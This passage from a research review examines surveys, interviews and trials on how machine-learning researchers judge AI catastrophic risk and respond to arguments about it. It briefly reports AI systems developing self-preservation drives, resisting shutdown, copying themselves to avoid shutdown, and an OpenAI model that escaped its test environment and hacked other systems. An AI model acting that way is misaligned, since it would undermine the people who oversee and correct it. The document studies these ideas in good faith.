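Later expert surveys have defined catastrophe more precisely, though none of those described here reports separate results for ML practitioners. In late 2025, researchers from the University of Queensland and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed 272 people, whom the University of Queensland (2026) describes as AI risk experts from industry, academia, government and the community. The respondents judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years.

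This sounds far more alarming than the AI Impacts result, but the study used a much lower threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026) defines catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. An expert could expect a cyberattack that causes more than $100 billion in losses and still think human extinction almost impossible. People who specialise in AI risk are also likely to be more worried than other AI researchers.

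The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance at 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 percent if AI can by then match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

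These conditional questions partly answer van Erven's objection, because they describe what the AI can do. They also show how people can disagree about the overall risk while agreeing about how dangerous each kind of AI would be. Suppose slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, and two researchers accept the panel's estimates. If one gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance, that researcher should put the overall risk at 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.8 percent. If the other gives it a 90 percent chance, the result is 9.2 percent. An argument about mistaken goals or resistance to shutdown would not bring them closer together, since they disagree only about the speed of progress.

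The same panel was fairly optimistic about AI in general. In a survey conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026, 57.5 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Survey | Fieldwork | What it asked about | Result |
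|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Autumn 2023 | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | The one thing that most worries researchers | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Queensland and MIT | Late 2025 | Catastrophe within five years, including losses above $100 billion | More than 10% for 18 of 24 types of risk |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | AI-caused deaths of over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |

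### "Controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent"

It is hard to infer people's reasons from a probability estimate, so Field asked AI experts how far they agreed with nine common claims about AI risk. The survey probably took place in summer 2024. Field invited 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10 percent replied. The table shows average agreement with six of the claims, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

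| Claim | Share who agreed | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| People can always turn off a badly behaved AI | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
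| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

Field's two clusters are groups of answers that tended to go together. Experts who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think people could always turn them off and the risks were overstated. Experts who expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The beliefs in each cluster fit together logically. For example, a tool without goals has no reason to resist being turned off. The pattern could therefore come from ordinary reasoning that starts with different ideas of what AI is, though loyalty to a camp could also produce it.

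The clusters do not divide the experts neatly into two groups. If 77 percent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent thought those risks were overstated, at least 20 percent thought both. These people might consider extinction unlikely but worth studying, or think the danger is real but exaggerated by the best-known people warning about it. Calling them "doomers" or "accelerationists" would misrepresent them.

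People in industry agreed most strongly that the risks were overstated, as one would expect if their incentives influenced them. But they were less confident than academics that people could always turn an AI off, and less inclined to call safety work a waste of time. The sample contained fewer than 20 people from industry, so any of these differences could easily be due to chance.

### Does unfamiliarity cause doubt?

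Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research on AI safety. In the survey's detailed results, 21 percent of the experts knew well or fairly well the idea of instrumental convergence, that an agent pursuing almost any goal would resist shutdown. About 16 percent knew a little about it, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The paper's abstract instead describes the 21 percent, the survey's best-known figure, as the share who had heard of the idea.

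Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in their answers, but some other comparisons look more striking. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15 percent thought that people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others.

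Familiarity with the vocabulary of AI risk could result from worry as easily as cause it. A researcher who suspects that AI is dangerous will probably read about the danger and pick up the vocabulary, while one who finds the idea silly has little reason to. If worry comes first, teaching sceptics the vocabulary might not change their minds.

The makeup of the sample could explain much of the correlation. About 9 percent of the respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship where Field did the study. They know the terms because of their jobs, and they rarely think the risks are overstated. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, and familiarity made no difference within either group, a plausible spread of scores would still give a correlation of roughly −0.2 across the whole sample, close to what Field found.

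Experts may also know an argument without knowing the term for it. About half expected advanced AIs to develop self-preservation drives, although most had either never heard of the theory that predicts them or knew it only by name. They may have worked out the idea themselves or met it in films. Field also gave participants a short reading, which barely changed their opinions. This too counts against the simplest version of the claim that unfamiliarity explains their views.

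Interviews are a better test than questions about vocabulary because the interviewer can explain the argument first. Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers this way in February and March 2022. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 of them were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences, in 2021. Gates used the example of an imaginary AI chief executive to present the arguments about mistaken goals and resistance to shutdown.

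Of the researchers, 41 percent had heard of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI pursue the goals people intend. Of the 95 who responded to the argument about mistaken goals, 55 said at some point that it was valid, including 30 who had not heard of alignment. The other 40 did not say so, even after a brief explanation. Those who had heard of alignment were only slightly more likely to accept the argument. Unfamiliarity was evidently no great obstacle for many researchers once someone had explained the idea.

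### What the interviewees objected to

The argument about resisting shutdown did about as well, with 55 of 91 researchers calling it valid at some point. These figures overstate support for the arguments, because they include people who also called them invalid. At least 18 people gave both verdicts on the argument about mistaken goals. All the counts from these interviews are approximate, because one person did most of the categorizing and Gates did not ask everyone every question.

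Many of the objections could be debated on their merits. Researchers said that designers would choose an objective that did not cause the problem, that testing would reveal faults before release, and that AI does not need to be perfectly aligned to be safe. Some pointed out that people also have conflicting goals, and society survives. Seven said they could not judge the safety of advanced AI without knowing what kind it was. Seventeen considered deliberate misuse a bigger problem, and 11 thought AI was less dangerous than other large-scale threats. These reasons are not in themselves evidence of defensiveness, although a researcher could give any of them defensively.

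In other answers, researchers expected someone else to deal with the problem. A common answer was that developers would solve alignment in the normal course of their work, and another was that people or other AI systems would supervise the dangerous systems. Many researchers assumed companies or governments would keep things under control. When Gates asked about working on alignment, 13 of the 55 who gave an answer were potentially interested, while 30 said no at some point. Those who weren't interested often said the problem was not theirs to address, because they had other skills and priorities.

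Passing responsibility to others can protect researchers' self-integrity, since it lets them admit that a danger exists without feeling guilty about it. It can also be sensible. Someone who studies medical images may be right to leave alignment to specialists, just as a heart surgeon leaves cancer to oncologists. Engineers have also watched their colleagues fix many faults that once looked serious. The answer would be suspicious if the researcher showed no interest in whether anybody was doing the work. A researcher who became more worried after learning that few people were working on alignment would have been relying on a mistaken belief.

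Progress since 2022 has weakened the objection that advanced AI is too far away to matter. Gates asked researchers when AI would be generally capable enough to replace people in all current jobs. Twenty-two percent thought this would never happen, and the most common reason was that they could not see the progress they had observed leading to it. Of the 75 percent who said at some point that it would happen, only about a third gave a date within 50 years. Gates's examples of recent progress included GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

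In spring 2026, by contrast, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median date for that agreement, if it happens, was 2050. The institute defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms a highly skilled professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation. Because the two groups and the two definitions differ, we can't tell from the figures exactly how far opinion has moved. The panel also predicted that by the end of 2026, the best AI would complete, with an 80 percent success rate, software tasks that take a person about 3 hours and 24 minutes. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, before the survey closed.

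Some of the researchers Gates interviewed also said they would want to see examples of these problems in existing systems before working on them. The experiments that Uuk and colleagues reviewed now provide some, though a researcher can still object that the evidence is limited.

A researcher whose only objection in 2022 was that advanced AI was centuries away should be more worried now. If that researcher is just as unworried but has a new objection, the original one may not have been the real reason. But people often have several reasons and mention only one, and some may have concluded from watching AI improve that it is easier to control than they expected. In the London survey, researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who disagreed to be most worried about existential risk or alignment (5 percent versus 1 percent), but they were also more likely to want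 AI developed as quickly as possible.

Several of Gates's results do not fit the idea that researchers were mainly protecting themselves. Thirty people said that advanced AI would never arrive, but nine of them also gave a date for it in the same conversation. Researchers who accepted both arguments tended to have more influential publications and to work at higher-ranked universities. If people resist because their identities are built on success in the field, we would expect the most successful to resist more. This pattern is weak evidence, because the analysis compared hundreds of pairs of characteristics and some were bound to appear related by chance. Highly successful researchers may also feel secure enough to accept an unwelcome idea, as people do after a self-affirmation exercise.

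### Political values and respect for science

*Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) is the closest thing to a cultural cognition study of AI scientists. In March and April 2022, Bao surveyed scientists in the United States who had published AI-related research. About 8 percent of those she contacted responded, and she analysed the answers of 2,199. They rated how likely AI was to have various harmful and beneficial effects, and reported their political views on economic and social issues.

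As cultural cognition would predict, conservative scientists saw less risk and more benefit in AI than liberal ones, but the relationships were weak. A scientist one standard deviation more conservative on social issues rated the risks 0.11 standard deviations lower, other things being equal. For economic issues the difference was 0.07. Political views and attitudes to science together explained about 5 percent of the variation in how risky the scientists thought AI was. The relationship with politics might be stronger in a more varied group, since most of these scientists were fairly liberal on social issues.

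The risks in Bao's analysis were greater inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberty and job losses, and the benefits included stronger national security and help in fighting terrorism. Liberals tend to worry more about inequality whatever its cause, and conservatives tend to care more about national security, so the results may reflect general political priorities more than opinions about AI. Bao did not ask about human extinction or loss of control, so the results cannot show whether conservative scientists are also less worried about extinction.

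One of Bao's other questions is more relevant to professional identity. Scientists who agreed more strongly that "scientists know best what is good for the public" saw slightly less risk in AI (a standardised coefficient of −0.09) and slightly more benefit (0.09). People who think highly of scientists may find it harder to believe that scientists are building something harmful, which would be consistent with identity threat. They might also expect competent scientists to deal with problems as they arise. The measure is rather crude because Bao used only this question, as answers to the full set of three were too inconsistent to combine.

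In Bao's study, the largest group of scientists, 41 percent, thought that AI had both high risks and high benefits. Another 23 percent saw mainly benefits, and 21 percent saw mainly risks. Such widespread mixed feelings help explain why so many researchers say that AI's benefits match or exceed its risks yet are still seriously worried about it.

### Employers, users and blame

Researchers in companies have more to lose financially from warnings about AI than most academics do. In the London survey, they were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They also named hype as their main worry more often (7 percent, compared with 4 percent elsewhere). Incentives could explain this, but so could career choice, as with the toxicologists who work in industry. Company researchers may also know more about what the latest systems can do, which could make them more or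 less worried. Employment made no clear difference on several other questions, such as whether computer scientists are best placed to understand AI's risks.

The worries that researchers chose could be a sign of identity protection. Nearly a quarter of the answers in the London survey mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues observe that such worries imply that the technology and its creators are neutral and that the problem lies in what users do with it. A researcher who blames users can admit that AI causes harm without admitting that building it was wrong. Researchers can't answer AI risk arguments this way, because the danger those arguments describe could arise even if every user had good intentions.

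But the same researchers were willing to hold their own profession responsible. Two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be accountable for their real-world effects, and most thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. Someone determined to protect the profession's reputation would probably have rejected both statements. Worrying about misuse is also reasonable for anyone who has seen criminals use AI to imitate a relative's voice.

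This openness may not extend to AI risk arguments, because accepting responsibility for misinformation is much easier than accepting that one's life's work might help to kill everyone. The London survey had no question about how researchers would feel about their own work if those arguments were right. They might have answered such a question quite differently, particularly those who had spent longest building the systems.

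## Trials that gave AI risk arguments to researchers and other readers

Surveys record what people believe about AI risk, but researchers need a trial to find out whether an argument changes those beliefs. Ideally, some people read the argument, others read something else, and a researcher compares the two groups' beliefs. Few people have run trials like this on ML practitioners. Most of the trials described here lacked a comparison group, had very few participants, or tested people outside machine learning.

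### Field's reading experiment

Field's survey of experts' familiarity with AI safety also included a small experiment. Participants rated nine statements about AI, including one about whether people exaggerate catastrophic risks. The survey software then gave each participant one of four texts at random. They read it for up to five minutes and rated the statements again.

Two of the texts argued that AI itself is dangerous. In one, the computer scientist Stuart Russell summarised the fear that capable systems will pursue goals their designers did not intend. The other was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future. A third text, by the technologist Bill Joy, warned mainly about other technologies. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, served as the baseline because it did not mention AGI or extinction.

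Participants became slightly more concerned about AI after reading, but the change could have been due to chance. Aschenbrenner's scenario had about the same effect as the WIRED article. Readers found Russell's text the most plausible and convincing of the four, but it did not clearly change their opinions more than the others did.

Field takes the small changes as a sign that experts have firm and coherent worldviews, and suggests that people may be defensive as well as slow to update. Some readers' written comments suggest ordinary disagreement instead. One reader complained that the text simply extended a trend, like predicting from past progress that transistors will eventually be smaller than physics allows. Another said the text offered drama but no evidence.

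About two-thirds of participants already knew at least a little about the alignment problem, so a five-minute summary may have told them nothing new and given them little reason to change their minds. A five-point agreement scale would probably also miss a rise from 1 to 3 percent in someone's estimate of the risk.

The experiment's greatest weakness was its small size. Of the 111 people who started the survey, 87 reached the final part, after the reading, or about 22 for each text. The 24 who left could also have biased the result. If irritated sceptics were more likely to give up during Aschenbrenner's scenario than during the WIRED article, the scenario's remaining readers would be more receptive, on average, than everyone who started it.

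### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually want a trial to have 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. They usually accept a 5 percent chance of a significant result when there is no effect.

Suppose a trial has two groups of n people and measures the effect size d. Chance makes d vary from one trial to the next, with a typical error of √(2/n), known as the standard error. A result is significant if d is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80 percent of the time, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, so the smallest effect that the trial can reliably detect is:

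d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

Rearranging this gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = 15.7/d²

Halving the effect size d quadruples n, the number of people needed per group. Researchers use the same calculation in practice. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of whether personalised stories make distant policy risks feel closer, aimed for 300 people per group to detect an effect of 0.23, close to the 297 that the formula gives.

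*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) provides a benchmark for persuasion. One of its experiments, with 1,406 participants, tested a single conversation in which an AI system openly argued against a participant's opinion of a policy. The conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. The study's eight-week attempt at covert persuasion had about a tenth of that effect.

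| Size of effect (d) | Where the figure comes from | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | The smallest effect that groups of 22 can reliably detect | 22 |
| 0.36 | One open conversation with an AI system | 121 |
| 0.23 | The target in *The As-If Machine* | 297 |
| 0.17 | The average effect of self-affirmation on accepting a health message | 543 |

Field's experiment could therefore reliably detect a difference between two texts only if it was at least about 0.84 standard deviations. Given how widely the experts' answers varied, that is a full point on the five-point scale, and few people would expect five minutes of reading to have so large an effect. It would move the average expert from being neutral about whether people exaggerate the risks to disagreeing that they do.

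A trial can detect smaller effects if it adjusts for people's earlier answers, because much of the variation in their final answers comes from differences that existed before they read anything. If earlier and final answers correlate at 0.8, the adjustment removes 64 percent of the variation in final answers, and groups of 22 can detect an effect of about 0.5. Even with the adjustment, an experiment of Field's size would miss an effect as large as the AI conversation's about half the time, compared with nearly four times in five without it.

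Field's results are good evidence that one short text can't transform experts' opinions. But they don't rule out an effect of the size typical of successful persuasion, and they provide very little evidence about whether the experts were defensive.

### The texts that researchers liked

In 2022, for *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns gave 28 researchers about three and a half hours of articles and talks on AI safety and asked how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each one. Gates and Burns had chosen the researchers at random from people with papers at leading machine-learning conferences in 2021.

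The researchers preferred technical material written for an ML audience, usually by other ML researchers. Their favourite was *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts by the ML researcher Jacob Steinhardt. A talk by Gates about what AI researchers think of the risks came second, and an article by Sam Bowman, who studies language models, came third. A talk on existential risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith came last of the eight. In their comments, they said they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or extinction. They wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence.

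Critics soon pointed out that Steinhardt's posts hardly discuss catastrophe. Their main claim is that AI systems can change in kind as they grow, which many sceptics would accept. The two pieces that argued most directly for extinction risk, by Carlsmith and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, were the two least popular, so researchers may have disliked the conclusion more than the style. Gates and Burns did not ask how much each piece had changed readers' minds, so the most popular piece could also have been the least persuasive. The results therefore don't show that a speaker should give practitioners a technical text and leave out the philosophy.

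Gates's talk is a partial exception, because it was popular but dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout. The researchers may have liked it because it presented their colleagues' views and objections. They also knew that Gates was running the study and would be paying them, which could have made their ratings kinder, although Gates observed that they seemed happy to criticise. Steinhardt's posts ranked first for liking, with an average of 5.7 out of 7, and Gates's talk ranked second with 5.4, a difference that could easily be chance.

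The same 28 people read everything in the same order, with the authors' names attached. They read Carlsmith's talk after gentler introductions by Russell, Bowman and Steinhardt, and might have reacted differently if it had come first. They might also have disliked Cotra's article less if it had carried a famous ML researcher's name. One reader of the study suggested swapping the names, as Javdani and Chang had already done with economists. If the ratings changed with the names, this would show that researchers were judging the speaker, though they might have good reasons for trusting one speaker more than another.

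Even asking people whether an argument is compelling can be misleading. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by AI Impacts, describes an informal poll that showed each American participant one of eleven arguments. Ten were arguments for AI risk. The other said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music, under a heading that presented this as a threat to humanity. Participants rated this dummy argument the third most compelling, although it was among the three that did least to increase their estimates of the danger.

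Popularity can matter for other reasons, such as whether people will pass a message on or act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly compared them and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about existential risk did worst, while those about jobs and children did best. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public, conclude that campaigners should talk about immediate harms. But their test did not measure whether the messages made people more worried about extinction. The extinction message could do that even for someone who is more willing to sign a petition about jobs.

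### Long discussions

In a conversation, people can raise objections and hear the answers. In a follow-up five to six months after Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 51 percent said that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said that it had led them to do something new at work.

The second figure is striking, because changing one's work takes much more effort than changing a survey answer. But nobody followed a comparison group of similar researchers who had not been interviewed, some of whom would also have taken an interest in AI safety over those months. If 10 percent would have done something new anyway, the interviews would account for only the other 5 percentage points. The interviewed researchers were also reporting their own behaviour to their interviewers. A "lasting effect" could include becoming more sceptical.

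The Forecasting Research Institute tried a much longer discussion in April and May 2023, which *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes. It brought together 11 people who thought an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 very unlikely and 11 who were concerned about one. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them.

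The participants read background material, debated online and met opponents in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's views. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about the longer-term risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

After all this, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25 to 20 percent. If we treat each median as one person's opinion, the sceptic's odds rose by a factor of 1.2. In the earlier example, a single good argument multiplied the odds by 3, which would have raised this sceptic's estimate to 0.30 percent. The sceptics may not have become more worried as a group, since their average estimate fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.46 percent.

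The concerned group's estimates changed more, but much of the change did not come from the discussion. Six members lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said that governments and the public had started taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The project had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the remaining change came from the sceptics' arguments.

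The sceptics had 80 hours to learn the arguments and could summarise them well, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for their position. Professional identity doesn't explain it very well either. Most superforecasters have no career in machine learning to defend, yet the sceptics remained about as sceptical as before. They may have had other identities to protect, such as being people who don't fall for dramatic predictions. But a good deal of their disagreement with the concerned group was substantive.

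Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental tasks by 2100 (90 percent for the median sceptic and 88 percent for the median concerned participant). They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, which the median concerned participant expected by 2045 and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics also thought that killing everyone would be difficult even for a very capable AI, and were more confident that society would respond to the danger.

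The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of a severely bad outcome from AI was 40 percent, and the sceptics' was 30 percent. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. Someone who gives such outcomes a 30 percent chance is not refusing to believe that AI could be dangerous.

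Concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities in real systems. One of the questions expected to reduce their disagreement most was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Yet learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

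Another informative crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that people would take their peers' change of mind as a sign that important evidence had appeared, rather than that they would follow their peers out of group loyalty. The project was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

### A blunt speaker at Harvard

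On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI risk for many years. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes answering questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

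*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports on an event that about 180 people attended. Of these, 89 completed matching questionnaires before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and the rest stayed in the same range.

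The table groups the results by how much people said they had heard or read about arguments for AI risk. It leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
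| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 10 people in the last row had called themselves experts in the arguments for AI risk, but nobody asked whether they could build a machine-learning system. Some may have been ML practitioners and others activists or philosophers. Their response to blunt warnings is therefore not direct evidence about whether technical skill makes people defensive.

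The pattern is roughly consistent with Bayes' rule, because newcomers heard arguments they had never considered, while people who knew the arguments well had already adjusted their beliefs. The experts had no obvious reason to start out more worried, and familiarity with the arguments was not clearly related to people's estimates before the event. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have better appreciated counterarguments such as the idea that training on human writing could help AI systems understand human values.

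There were also too few experts to draw a firm conclusion. Only two of the 10 changed their estimates. Both lowered them, which would happen a quarter of the time if each was equally likely to go up or down. The lack of any increase is a little more informative, since it would happen about 8 percent of the time if experts were as likely to raise their estimates as people who had heard a great deal.

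Bluntness showed no sign of backfiring at this event, but the audience was unusually receptive. Attendees had chosen to come to a talk with an alarming title, and more than half already put the risk at 40 percent or higher. Some may have given higher answers afterwards because they thought the organisers wanted them to. The event had no control group, so nobody knows what a gentler talk would have achieved. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the evaluation, which is a reason for someone else to repeat it.

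### Experiments with the public

Larger experiments on the general public show that a short warning can change opinions, usually modestly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines about existential risk, each with a short introduction. Others saw items about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group saw none.

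The warnings raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale in the two experiments that measured this. If the public's answers vary about as much as those of Field's experts, the effect is roughly 0.2 standard deviations, which explains why Hoes and Gilardi could detect it and Field could not. The headlines did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms, which is the effect critics of extinction warnings had feared. Participants were more concerned about those harms than about existential catastrophe throughout.

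In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared how wording and content affect readers' views of AI. They gave 718 Americans neutral articles about AI, half of which described it in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks". The human terms made little or no difference to what readers believed about AI. Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and were less confident that testing could make it safe, but the results were inconclusive on whether they worried more about losing control of AI.

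This suggests that a text's claims matter more than small choices of wording, although describing AI in human terms is very different from insulting the reader. The Doomsday result is also tentative because there was no control group. The questions about safety testing differed before and after the reading, which could have affected the answers. The question about society was the same both times, so the change there is more convincing.

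Real incidents may persuade people who distrust the speaker. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious showed messages about AI to groups of American conservatives and liberals, who recorded their reactions on dials. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), warnings from the heads of AI companies were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. When the consultancy instead told the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, catastrophic risks seemed plausible to both groups.

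Conservatives could have found an incident more persuasive than an executive's opinion because it is better evidence, even if they were no less defensive. An incident also resembles what the sceptical superforecasters said would change their minds. But Engagious published no figures and changed other parts of the message at the same time, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Counterarguments can cancel or reverse the effect of an argument. In the main round of the AI Impacts poll, 500 people saw no counterarguments; 20 percent raised their estimates and 15 percent lowered them, for an average increase of about 1.3 percentage points. In the first round, 40 people saw counterarguments listed underneath, and 21 lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. AI Impacts describes the poll as "small and scrappy", and people's answers also depended on whether they typed a number, moved a slider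 or pressed a button. Still, many ML practitioners can supply their own counterarguments, so an argument that moves the public slightly may not move practitioners at all, even if they aren't being defensive.

### A trial that could test for identity threat

A better trial would recruit ML practitioners and vary both their state of mind and the tone of the argument. Before reading, half would do a self-affirmation exercise about a value unrelated to AI, and the other half would do the usual control exercise. Half of each group would then read a plain version of an AI risk argument, and the other half would read a confrontational version that also said the reader's profession is reckless and must stop. Both versions would contain the same evidence and name the same author.

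This gives four groups, and comparing them could help separate identity threat from other explanations. Suppose sceptics who haven't affirmed a value rate the plain argument 4.0 out of 7 and the confrontational one 3.5. If affirmation raises the second rating to 4.0 and leaves the first unchanged, the insult was probably making them defensive. If it changes neither, they may trust a hostile speaker less. If all four groups give the same rating, the tone didn't matter, and the trial wouldn't support identity threat as a reason for their doubts.

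Each participant should also rate a weak argument, to check that affirmation doesn't just make people more agreeable. All the arguments should be new to the participants. People who already accept AI risk should take part in a parallel trial, with plain and confrontational versions of an argument that the danger is small.

The trial would have to be large. If affirmation helped equally with both tones, the researchers could combine the groups and detect an effect of 0.17 with about 1,090 sceptics in total. But the identity explanation predicts that affirmation will help more with the confrontational version, and detecting a difference between two effects takes more people. If affirmation had an effect of 0.17 with the confrontational version and none with the plain one, each of the four groups would need about 1,090 people, or more than 4,300 altogether.

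If participants first rated similar arguments, and those ratings had a correlation of 0.8 with their later ones, the total number needed would fall to about 1,560. That would still mean inviting around 11,000 researchers at the AI Impacts survey's response rate of roughly one in seven, and more if many who replied were not sceptics.

The researchers should also count how many people stop reading in each group, since an insulting text may drive away the people it offends most. A control group reading about something unrelated would show how much estimates of catastrophe change without any argument. Several months later, the team could ask everyone for their estimates again and check whether anyone had run an extra safety test or taken up work on alignment. A practitioner who found the argument persuasive but did not act on it might be responding to incentives at work, or might reasonably have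 decided that other people were responsible for addressing a 3 percent risk.

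## What researchers and advocates report from experience

No one appears to have run a trial of that kind, so people who give advice on presenting AI risk mostly draw on their own experience. Some researchers have described how they changed their minds about the danger, or why they didn't, and some advocates have described which conversations went well. Researchers can use these accounts to find mechanisms to test, but not to estimate how common those mechanisms are, because people who publish their inner struggles are probably not typical and, as Kunda argued, people rarely notice when their own reasoning is biased.

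### Yoshua Bengio's change of mind

Bengio understood the case for AI risk several years before it worried him. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he recalled reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which made him more aware that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He had not yet absorbed what this meant emotionally for himself and his career, and he went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way".

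He also had reasons. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory performed so poorly that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to benefit from AI long before it became dangerous. He thought it would be difficult to design safeguards for human-level AI in advance, because he imagined it would work quite differently from existing systems, but he was glad other people studied AI safety.

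ChatGPT changed Bengio's mind, though not immediately. When OpenAI released it in November 2022, he first looked for failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was impressed by its command of language. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning, probably without any fundamental change in design, and he had already spent over two years on a method that might close the remaining gap. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. After reading more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

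Bengio's explanation for the delay is close to Steele's idea of self-integrity. Bengio writes that most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, so they dismiss the thought that they may have contributed to something destructive, or look for reassuring arguments. In TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he compares the experience to believing you have acted well all your life and then hearing that you have been building a bomb.

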